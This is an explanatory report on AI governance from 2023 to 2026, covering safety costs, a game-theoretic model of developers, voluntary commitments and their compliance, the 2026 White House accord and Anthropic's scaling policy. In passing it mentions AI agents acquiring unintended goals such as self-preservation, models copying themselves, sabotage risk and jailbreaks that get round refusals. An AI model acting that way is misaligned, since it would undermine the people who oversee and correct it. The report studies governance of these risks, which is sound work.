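# What AI governance outcomes from 2023 to 2026 imply about coordination absorbing safety costs

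## What a safety cost is and how coordination could absorb it

Frontier developers are the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They all test new models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse harmful requests and monitor how they behave once customers have them. Some of this work is good for business, because customers prefer a model that does as they ask. Other safety measures delay a system's release, make it more expensive to run or make it perform worse, and a company that adopts them alone may lose business to rivals that do not. Between 2023 and late 2026, companies and governments tried to get rivals to adopt such measures together, through voluntary pledges, published company policies, state and European law, and talks between states. How far they succeeded bears on whether it makes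 sense for safety researchers to develop methods that a company could use only if its competitors did too.

A safety cost is the money, time or capability a developer gives up to make a system safer. Researchers more often call it an "alignment tax" or "safety tax", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what people want. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, warns that "tax" can mislead because the term covers developers' time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. In the best case the entry describes, there is no tax, and a safe system performs as well as an unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. In the worst case, making the system safe removes all of its usefulness, so the only choice is between an unsafe system and none.

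### Running cost, delay and lost capability

Running cost is the money and computing power that a safety measure uses. If a second model screens every request for signs of work on a biological weapon, the developer pays for that screening with each request.

Delay is the time between having a model that customers would buy and releasing it. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay Jan Leike wrote while he led alignment work at OpenAI, lists the steps the company took to turn a raw language model into one that followed instructions. Staff collected prompts and example answers, trained the model on them, had people compare its outputs, trained it again on the comparisons and tested the result. This took about nine months for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. By the time of the essay, OpenAI could reuse much of the data and code, and the process took about three months.

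Lost capability is whatever the safer system can no longer do, or does less well. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, whose cautious restrictions also blocked some legitimate uses. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. Leike concedes that the products differed in other ways and that he can show only a correlation.

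A developer can often exchange one kind of safety cost for another. Suppose a safer model gives slightly worse answers, but matches the old model if it produces two answers to every question and keeps the better one. The developer can then recover the lost capability by doubling its computing bill, which Leike would count as a 100% tax. He thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. This is a judgement about the market for early language models, and he offers no measurement to support it.

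It also assumes that the safety cost applies to everything the system does. Ozzie Gooen's *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* (2026) drops this assumption. If a safety treatment multiplies computing cost by 100, but the developer applies it only to the one action in a thousand that could lead to catastrophe, the total bill rises by roughly 10%. Someone has to identify those actions in advance. Gooen suggests arranging work so that the critical steps pass through a narrow channel, much as a firm gives only a few employees access to its bank account. This considerably reduces the running cost of safety but does little about delay, because a developer has to hold back the whole release.

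A safety measure does not always carry a cost. *The case for a negative alignment tax* gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's comparisons of its answers. The leading companies all adopted it because, the essay argues, they needed it to compete. It cites a 2022 Anthropic paper which found that such training improved large models, while models below about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) lost some capability. Whether a technique carries a cost can therefore depend on the size of the model. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) accounts for this kind of variation by treating the cost as a function of the technology's capability. Under this approach, a problem that researchers can solve permanently has a cost that is high for a while and then falls away, while a problem that needs constant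 attention has a cost that never ends. The difference matters for coordination because rivals might cooperate through a single year of high costs but fail to keep cooperating if the costs were permanent.

### Reducing the cost or getting it paid

*Alignment Tax* sets out two responses to a safety cost, as distinguished by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who did much to popularise the idea. One is to reduce the cost, by improving the safe methods or by steering development towards kinds of AI that are easier to make safe. The other is to make companies and governments willing to bear the cost and delay deployment until a system is safe.

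Researchers who take the first approach have to aim for competitive techniques, meaning methods with a safety cost low enough that a developer would adopt them even if its rivals did not. To meet this demanding standard, they must compare each method with the best system that a rival that neglects safety could build, repeat the comparison as models grow, and be ready to drop a method that works well but has too high a safety cost. However, they need nobody's agreement, because developers would adopt the resulting methods out of self-interest.

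The second course leaves room for coordination-dependent techniques, which are too costly for a developer to adopt unless its rivals bear a similar cost. Coordination here means any pledge, law or treaty under which competing developers bear a safety cost together. It absorbs the cost if they keep the safety measure without losing their place to rivals who skip it. A researcher on this course can first ask what would make a system safest and consider the cost later, but the technique may go unused if developers never coordinate. Someone also has to produce evidence of danger strong enough to persuade company boards and legislators, and tests that let outsiders check whether a developer has applied the technique.

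Non-agentic design is one technique whose cost may be large. A non-agentic system is built to answer questions or make predictions, not to pursue goals by acting in the world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It combines a world model that generates theories to explain the data with an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities. They argue that current training methods can give an AI agent goals its makers never specified, such as self-preservation, and that a system trained only to explain is much less likely to act on such goals. To guard against hidden agency, they would fix the training objective independently of any interaction with the real world. They would also ask the system about an imagined world in which it does not exist, so that it cannot make its own forecasts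 come true.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the leading companies are concentrating on agents, systems that plan and act across almost all the tasks people perform. A developer that sold only a Scientist AI would leave to its rivals every customer who wants a job done and not just analysed. The amount of lost business is hard to estimate because in 2025 the design was still mainly a research plan. Bengio and colleagues argue that science would lose little, since a system's probabilities can guide the choice of experiments without the system acting. They also propose a much cheaper use, in which the Scientist AI serves as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's proposed action could do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. A developer could then keep selling the agent and pay only a running cost for the checks. The same line of research might therefore yield a fairly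 competitive technique if the non-agentic system supplements the agent, or one that depends heavily on coordination if it replaces the agent.

### A game between two developers

A developer might refuse a safety cost that it would gladly see every developer accept. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe this in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if all took care, but each expects to gain by cutting corners. The small game below illustrates the problem with made-up numbers.

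Suppose two developers each decide once whether to pay for safety, without seeing the other's decision. Safety costs c = 3. If only one pays, it loses m = 5 in market position because its product arrives later or does less, and its rival gains the same 5. Each developer that doesn't pay also creates a risk of accidents, with an expected loss of a = 4 to itself and 4 to the other, because a serious accident with one company's model would lead to lawsuits, public anger and emergency rules affecting the whole industry.

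| | Rival pays for safety | Rival neglects safety |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for safety | Developer −3, rival −3 | Developer −12, rival +1 |
| Developer neglects safety | Developer +1, rival −12 | Developer −8, rival −8 |

If both developers bear the safety cost, each loses 3. If neither does, each loses 8, with 4 from its own accident risk and 4 from the other's. If only one does, it loses 12: 3 from the safety cost, 5 from lost market position and 4 from its rival's accident risk. The rival gains 5 in market position and loses 4 from its own accident risk, for a net gain of 1.

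If its rival is safe, a developer gets +1 by neglecting safety and −3 by being safe. If the rival is unsafe, the developer gets −8 by neglecting safety and −12 by being safe. Neglect is better by 4 either way, so both developers neglect safety and end at −8, although both would have preferred −3.

Suppose next that a regulator imposes an expected penalty F on any developer that neglects safety. Against a safe rival, paying for safety is the better choice when

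−c > m − a − F, that is, when F > c + m − a.

Against an unsafe rival it is better when

−c − m − a > −2a − F, which again gives F > c + m − a.

With these numbers, the threshold is 3 + 5 − 4 = 4. If the expected penalty is above 4, safety is the better choice whatever the rival does. The expected penalty is the fine times the chance of incurring it, so if the regulator catches one breach in four, the fine has to exceed 16.

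The developers should want such a regulator only while c is below 2a, here 8, because joint safety leaves each at −c and joint neglect leaves each at −2a. Above that, both would prefer joint neglect and would resist a rule requiring safety. A legislature might still be right to impose the rule, because a includes only the developers' own losses. Askell and colleagues expect much of the harm from AI accidents to fall on people other than the company and its customers.

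The threshold formula also implies that cost-reducing research has to bring c + m below a. A technique is then competitive in this game, meaning that no penalty is necessary. With m fixed at 5 that can never happen, even for a technique that costs nothing to run, but in practice m depends on the kind of cost. Screening that customers do not notice costs money but drives few of them away, while a long delay or the loss of an ability they rely on could drive away many.

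Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: trust that the other side will cooperate, a large gain from mutual cooperation, a small loss to a company that cooperates alone, a small gain to one that cheats, and a large loss when everyone cheats. In this game, neglect is better by 4 whether a developer puts the chance of a safe rival at 10% or 99%, so a pledge that only made each company trust the other more would not change what either does. For that, the payoffs have to change. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety is that regulation, liability and customers already make carelessness expensive. They also compare two American schemes of self-regulation. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects nuclear plants and has an agreement with a federal regulator that can monitor the programme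 and impose sanctions. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's scheme, has no such agreement, and people who study self-regulation generally consider it the less successful of the two.

A penalty that is too small is also harmful. With an expected penalty of 3, both developers still neglect safety, and each ends at −11 instead of −8. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) reaches a stronger result with a different model, in which a generalist and a specialist bargain over how to share revenue after a regulator announces its rules. In that model, weak rules can make the technology less safe than no rules, while well-targeted rules can raise safety and leave both companies better off.

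### What the game leaves out

Real developers interact repeatedly, so they can punish cheating in later rounds, which is impossible in a single round. Suppose each takes safety measures as long as the other does, and stops for good once the other cheats. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer gives to the next round relative to the present one. Cheating brings +1 once and −8 in every later round, for a weighted average of 1 − 9w, while staying safe brings −3 every round. Staying safe is better when w exceeds 4/9, so moderate patience is enough to sustain safety without a regulator.

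That calculation assumes that a breach is discovered after one round. If it stays hidden for two, the cheat collects +1 twice and w has to exceed 2/3. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same difficulty in a fuller model. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from not at all to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the leading firm's capability passes the level that safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When a firm can build up capabilities internally before rivals see them, it can gain a larger lead before anyone responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Askell and colleagues add that an agreement may be too vague for anyone to say whether a company has broken it. Doubt about compliance therefore weakens retaliation between rivals and lowers the chance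 of a fine.

The game also treats the danger, a, as known, but in reality developers have to guess it, and their guesses differ. A developer that puts a at 1 would compare a safety cost of 3 with a joint loss of 2 and see no reason to coordinate. One that puts it at 9 would adopt safety measures alone, since c + m is only 8. Fudenberg and Koh show that the level of risk strongly affects the outcome even when both firms agree on it. At low risk, flat-out racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it alone, and lasting restraint is not. At high risk, only restraint is an equilibrium. In between, both are possible, so one pair of firms could race while an identical pair holds back, because of what each firm expected of the other. Trust, which made no difference in the one-round game, may then decide the outcome. Faster safety research helps restraint, but when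 risk rises linearly with the gap, racing remains a possible equilibrium even if safety research moves almost as fast as development.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds. Safe development moved a player one step forward, while unsafe development moved them a step and a half and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also added to the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Participants' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. The most reliable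 predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The findings on opponents' choices and falling behind were exploratory, the setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, and volunteers playing for small stakes are in a very different position from a company board. Still, the findings suggest that one visible defection can prompt another even when the payoffs have not changed.

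A national regulator can usually penalise only the developers within its reach, not their rivals abroad. Suppose the expected penalty is 5 and applies to only one of the two developers. That developer now pays for safety, because it ends at −12 instead of the −13 it would get by neglecting it. Its foreign rival carries on as before and rises from −8 to +1. The regulated company would have had −8 with no law at all, which gives it a strong argument for repeal. Askell and colleagues note that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so national rules may lead governments to compete to offer the lightest regulation.

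This gives four questions to ask about any pledge, law or agreement that might absorb a safety cost. First, what cost did it impose? A rule that requires only what developers already do doesn't test whether coordination can absorb a cost, however many of them sign. Second, whom did it bind, and which serious rivals did it leave out? Third, how could anyone have detected a breach, and would the penalty, multiplied by the chance of detection, have exceeded the gain from cheating? Fourth, when a model's dangerous capability or a legal deadline triggered the cost, did the developers bear it or change the terms?

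## Voluntary pledges to governments

A government can ask rival AI developers to promise publicly that they will all take the same costly safety measure. This takes no legislation, so the companies can start within weeks. If every serious competitor makes the promise, a company that delays a model for testing can expect its rivals to do the same, and can therefore expect to lose fewer customers to them. The only penalty for breaking the promise is the risk of losing the trust of customers, staff and officials, unless legislators respond with a law.

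In the game in the previous section, a developer chose safety only if the expected penalty for neglecting it exceeded 4. If a company would lose 10 in reputation when caught breaking a promise, outsiders would have to notice more than 40% of breaches to deter it. Whether companies keep a costly pledge therefore depends on precise wording and on their disclosing enough for outsiders to see a breach.

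### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, among them Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, signed in September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. They all promised to:

- test models before release through red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to make a model do harm;
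- share information about risks with each other and with governments;
- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images;
- publish reports on their models' abilities, limits and safety tests;
- carry out research on risks to society;
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

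The companies said they would keep these commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them a "bridge to government action". Nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies complied.

The July text was also limited to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company slightly behind the leaders could release one model after another without the pledge applying to any of them. The September text covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

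### How far the companies kept their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the text the companies had signed. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if those publications showed that it had done what the excerpt described, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

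Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52% in their published abstract. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple, which had signed less than six months before the cut-off, scored lowest at 13%. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better. If so, a high score partly reflects what a company would have done without the pledge, and is weak evidence of whether the pledge led it to bear a cost.

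The scores by commitment provide a rough test of whether companies were less likely to keep promises that cost more. The paper does not estimate costs, so the cost descriptions in the last column are this report's judgement.

| Commitment | Average score | Likely cost to a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Low, since an industry standard exists |
| Public reporting | 64% | Low for abilities, higher for unflattering test results |
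| Research on societal risks | 55% | Flexible, since a modest effort can earn the point |
| Information sharing | 53% | Almost nothing to join a forum, more to give a government access |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Expert time and possible delay |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | Flexible |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Modest payments and repair work |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Security staff and restrictions on researchers |

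Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on model-weight security, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple. (One table in the paper shows full marks for Palantir, which would raise the average to 23%, but the abstract and the text include Palantir among the zeros.) Scores were also low for red-teaming, which can delay a release. The top score, for marking audio and image content, is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and earned the points by default. The other eight still averaged 84%.

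Cost doesn't explain the whole ranking. Rewards for reporting flaws are cheap for companies of this size, yet half the signatories scored zero on them. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology, which would also have cost little. Some companies also had little reason to do what they had promised. A firm that builds products on other companies' models has few weights to protect, and Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for asking the same of every company.

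Restricting the comparison to the six Frontier Model Forum members removes most of that problem. By the paper's scores, those six average 83% on information sharing and 81% on public reporting, but 67% on red-teaming and 44% on model-weight security. The same pattern appears within single commitments. All sixteen signatories had joined an information-sharing forum, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the institute examine their models directly. They were also the only two whose red-teaming covered every risk the commitment named.

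All these figures measure disclosure, and a company can do more than it publishes. This caveat matters most for security, where publishing details of the defences could help a thief, and least for public reporting, the one commitment that companies could break simply by not publishing. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market incentives, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published safety evaluations. Most of the companies at the frontier therefore kept this part of the promise.

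The rubric could also score companies too generously. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. A binary score also cannot distinguish a company that spent a few days on red-teaming from one that delayed a launch for months. The study offers some support for the view that companies neglect promises that take a lot of money or time to keep, but it does not measure how much of either any company spent on keeping one.

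Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first pledges, shows how little the wording required. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, told the outlet that most companies technically met most commitments but often carried them out weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta all paid outsiders to find flaws, but their schemes excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. Stein-Perlman thought even a scheme with many such exclusions arguably complied. He also found that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a test the commitments mention explicitly. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor to self-replication.

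### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Only nine of them had also signed the American pledges in Washington. The new signatories included Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. The Seoul commitments covered several serious rivals that the American pledges had not, though most Chinese developers did not sign.

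The signatories promised to publish a safety framework, a policy stating which safeguards each dangerous capability requires, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. None of the White House commitments could have cost a company as much. However, each company set its own limits, so it could influence when, if ever, it would bear that cost.

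By the Paris summit, at least nine of the sixteen signatories had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs before the Seoul summit. Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon published within about a week of the Paris summit, which suggests that a fixed date and a public occasion can prompt a company to act. xAI produced only a draft, which applied to models it was not yet developing. It said it would revise the draft within three months but took about six. Mistral and Zhipu missed the deadline.

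Meeting the deadline took little more than the staff time needed to write a document. The outcome shows that most of the leading Western developers would do that much work when their rivals did too. Whether they would also give up a valuable model depends on what they wrote in the frameworks.

### Two promises with a price

On 5 July 2023, about two weeks before the White House announcement, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work, over four years. It made this promise to the public, not to a government, and no rival had to match it. The chips could otherwise have trained new models or served paying customers, so using them for this work had an obvious commercial cost.

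Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported the same month that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, citing people familiar with its work. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team. The company said that spreading the team's members across other research groups would help it meet its safety goals, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Leike that there was much more to do.

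The promise was also hard to check. OpenAI had not published how much computing power it had secured by July 2023, or said how it would spread the 20% over the four years, so it could have delivered very little in the first year and still claimed to be on course. It was also unclear whether alignment work by other teams counted. Leike's resignation did some damage to OpenAI's reputation, but only because insiders spoke up. The case is evidence that a company may not keep an expensive promise it makes alone, as the game in the previous section implies. It does not show what OpenAI would have done if Google and Anthropic had promised the same share.

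Rival companies had all promised to test their models before release, a commitment that burdens them mainly by delaying releases. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. For GPT-4o, in May 2024, it completed internal testing in one week, according to a Washington Post report cited by Transformer. One employee told the Post that colleagues had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models. The company said automated tests had made the process more efficient.

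Both accounts could be partly true. Automation lowers the safety cost, and a company that learns to run the same tests in a tenth of the time has not broken its pledge. But automation mostly speeds up existing tests, and outside experts looking for unexpected dangers still need time with the model. The White House text set no minimum testing period, so even a one-week test arguably complied.

The same problem persisted in 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises a New York Times report based on internal OpenAI emails. According to the Times, OpenAI executives called for faster model testing, the testing went ahead without appropriate security checks, and the company ignored staff concerns about security. This was months before the hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, set off that summer's safety debate.

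Publishing test results takes fewer resources than running the tests, but it can still delay a launch. Developers usually publish them in a model card or system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, limits and safety tests. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later, saying the first release had been experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, and Google replied that it was keeping them. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

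OpenAI's explanation fits the July 2023 text, which covered only models more powerful than anything on the market. A customer or legislator accusing the company of a breach would first have to show that the text covered the model in question. In Google's case, outsiders noticed the delay and complained publicly, but the Seoul commitments gave them no further recourse. Public complaints may be a proportionate response to a late document, but they would hardly deter a company that stood to gain a large lead by skipping the tests themselves.

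### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a new pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its terms, which set out four "layers of controls and audits". Each company is to:

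- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and any hacking by the models themselves;
- give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same thing;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them.

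The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and accepted that it might make sense to write the steps into law over time. For now the accord has no legal force. Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and that Trump, who opposes federal legislation, called the agreement "morally binding". In 2023 the signatories could expect regulation if self-restraint failed, but that threat was weaker by 2026, at least at the federal level.

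Companies still face some pressure to keep their pledges. Ruberry reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission will lead the administration's new task force on AI. The commission can already pursue companies that deceive the public, so it might bring a case against a company that advertised an audit and never held it. Nobody has tested this, and a case would be harder to win if the company had held a superficial audit. Stan reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) that the task force also told developers to report incidents.

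The accord originally came without dates. On 3 December the task force met the companies, with SpaceX, another of Musk's firms, listed in place of xAI, and agreed some. CNA gives them from the White House statement:

| Date | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls |
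| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need to develop standards for auditing the controls, according to *EUA*, a report on the same statement in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which thought the meeting gave the agreement more weight but called the agreement nonbinding.

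The accord's main addition to the 2023 commitments is the outside audit. Wang and colleagues had criticised those commitments because nobody could verify them, and an auditor with good access could detect breaches that no reader of company publications would find. The accord also makes part of the board responsible and covers a model's behaviour during training, whereas the 2023 text concentrated on tests before release. The dates are easy to check because by January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is.

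The public may still learn very little. Under the quoted terms, the reports go to the board committee and companies don't have to publish them, whereas the 2023 commitments promised public reports. Each company also picks and presumably pays its own auditor, who may be reluctant to upset a client. If a bad audit stays confidential, the company's reputation doesn't suffer, and reputational damage is almost the only penalty under a voluntary pledge. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but finds that it leaves questions open.

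The accord requires fairly little so far. An audit team and a committee add only small running costs for companies of this size. Nothing in the four layers requires a company to delay a model, limit its abilities or slow down, although several signatories had spent September discussing whether the industry should do that. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said after the signing that there was "no conflict" between innovation and safety. If he is right, the companies have little need for an accord to share the cost. The list of signatories is also narrower than in earlier rounds. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed in 2023 and at Seoul, did not sign, and neither did any developer based outside the United States.

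As of early December 2026, none of the deadlines had passed, so the accord had no record of compliance to assess. How much each auditor can see and which standard it applies will matter more than whether all six companies name an auditor on time, since the companies themselves say that standards for such audits still need work. Only the accord's duty to fix problems could become expensive. If an auditor reported a week before a major launch that a company's monitoring does not work, the board committee would have to delay the release or break the company's commitment.

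## Company safety frameworks and their clauses about competitors

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish policies stating when they would hold a model back. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had published the first such policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. The policies rest on if-then commitments, under which a company will apply specified safeguards or stop if a model reaches a specified dangerous capability.

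A company bears almost none of the safety costs of a promise like this until a model reaches the threshold, perhaps years later. By then, a rival may be about to release a similar model with weaker safeguards. Several developers therefore added clauses about what they would do if a competitor took less care. These clauses are the closest thing to a public record of which safety costs each company expects to bear alone.

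### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic's rules on chemical and biological weapons show the four steps.

1. The company sets a capability threshold. Anthropic's is a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
2. It tests new models to find out whether they have reached the threshold.
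3. If a model has, the company applies safeguards that it chose in advance. Anthropic calls its package for this threshold ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. The package includes classifiers, which are models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, along with rewards for people who find ways round them and extra security for the model's weights.
4. If the safeguards are not ready, the company pauses development or release until they are.

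The third step mostly adds running costs. The fourth causes a delay whose length nobody can know in advance, because the company has to wait until the safeguards are built.

The second step proved harder than Anthropic had expected. In a post explaining its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around the biological threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but found that it had a weak case for asking other companies to do the same because it was uncertain about the risk.

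This ambiguity gives a company discretion over when its promise takes effect. Williams and Freund point out that it also gives the company a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

### Anthropic's policy before 2026

In the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic described the first as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Both versions had an exception for competition, and Williams and Freund trace how it widened.

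Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". It gave the example of a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, where AI would help with the defence. Version 2.0, published in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards even without an imminent catastrophe, if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

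Anthropic revised the policy twice more in 2025, and its changelog lists no change to the competitor clause in either revision. Version 2.1, in March, clarified which capabilities would require safeguards stronger than ASL-3. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, narrowed the threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. It now excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders.

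Later that month Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time, so it had relaxed part of the standard just before having to meet it. It argued that the biological threat involves many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. This is a reasonable argument about biological weapons, but an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion if no launch had been approaching.

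Even so, Anthropic kept this if-then commitment. It built the classifiers and has left them in place since, without requiring any rival to do the same. It says it did this "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". ASL-3 was therefore close to a competitive technique, and some other companies later introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. The case is weak evidence of what a company would do if the required safeguard were much more expensive.

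That situation seemed to be approaching by early 2026. Anthropic's old policy required the company to write an "affirmative case" if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher there. This document would explain how Anthropic had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own to an acceptable level. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with one that did not include the threshold.

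### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, opens with an argument about collective action. It says that the danger to society depends on what every frontier developer does, whereas the old policy committed Anthropic to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what others did. According to the new policy, if one developer paused to build safeguards while its rivals carried on without them, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry.

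Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore abandoned the pause because of a forecast, not because a careless rival had forced it to. The old policy already had a clause for that situation.

The argument also depends on how much good a leading safety-minded company does. Society loses out when Anthropic falls behind if its research and example make everyone's models less dangerous, but a pause would look much better if its presence at the frontier mainly makes rivals move faster. An AI company has an obvious interest in believing that it reduces the danger, and version 3.0 contains no estimate that would help an outsider decide.

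In its accompanying post, Anthropic gave reasons besides competition. It said that some of the safeguards it had envisaged for more capable models might be impossible for any company to build alone, and cited a report by RAND, a US research organisation that grades the security of model weights on a five-level scale. RAND considers the top level, meant to stop the world's most capable hacking institutions, "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time its models became dangerous enough to need such safeguards, but it now thought that government action was too slow and the political climate too hostile to regulation.

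Version 3.0 accordingly divides safeguards into two columns. The first lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other developers do. The second lists its recommendations for every frontier developer, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

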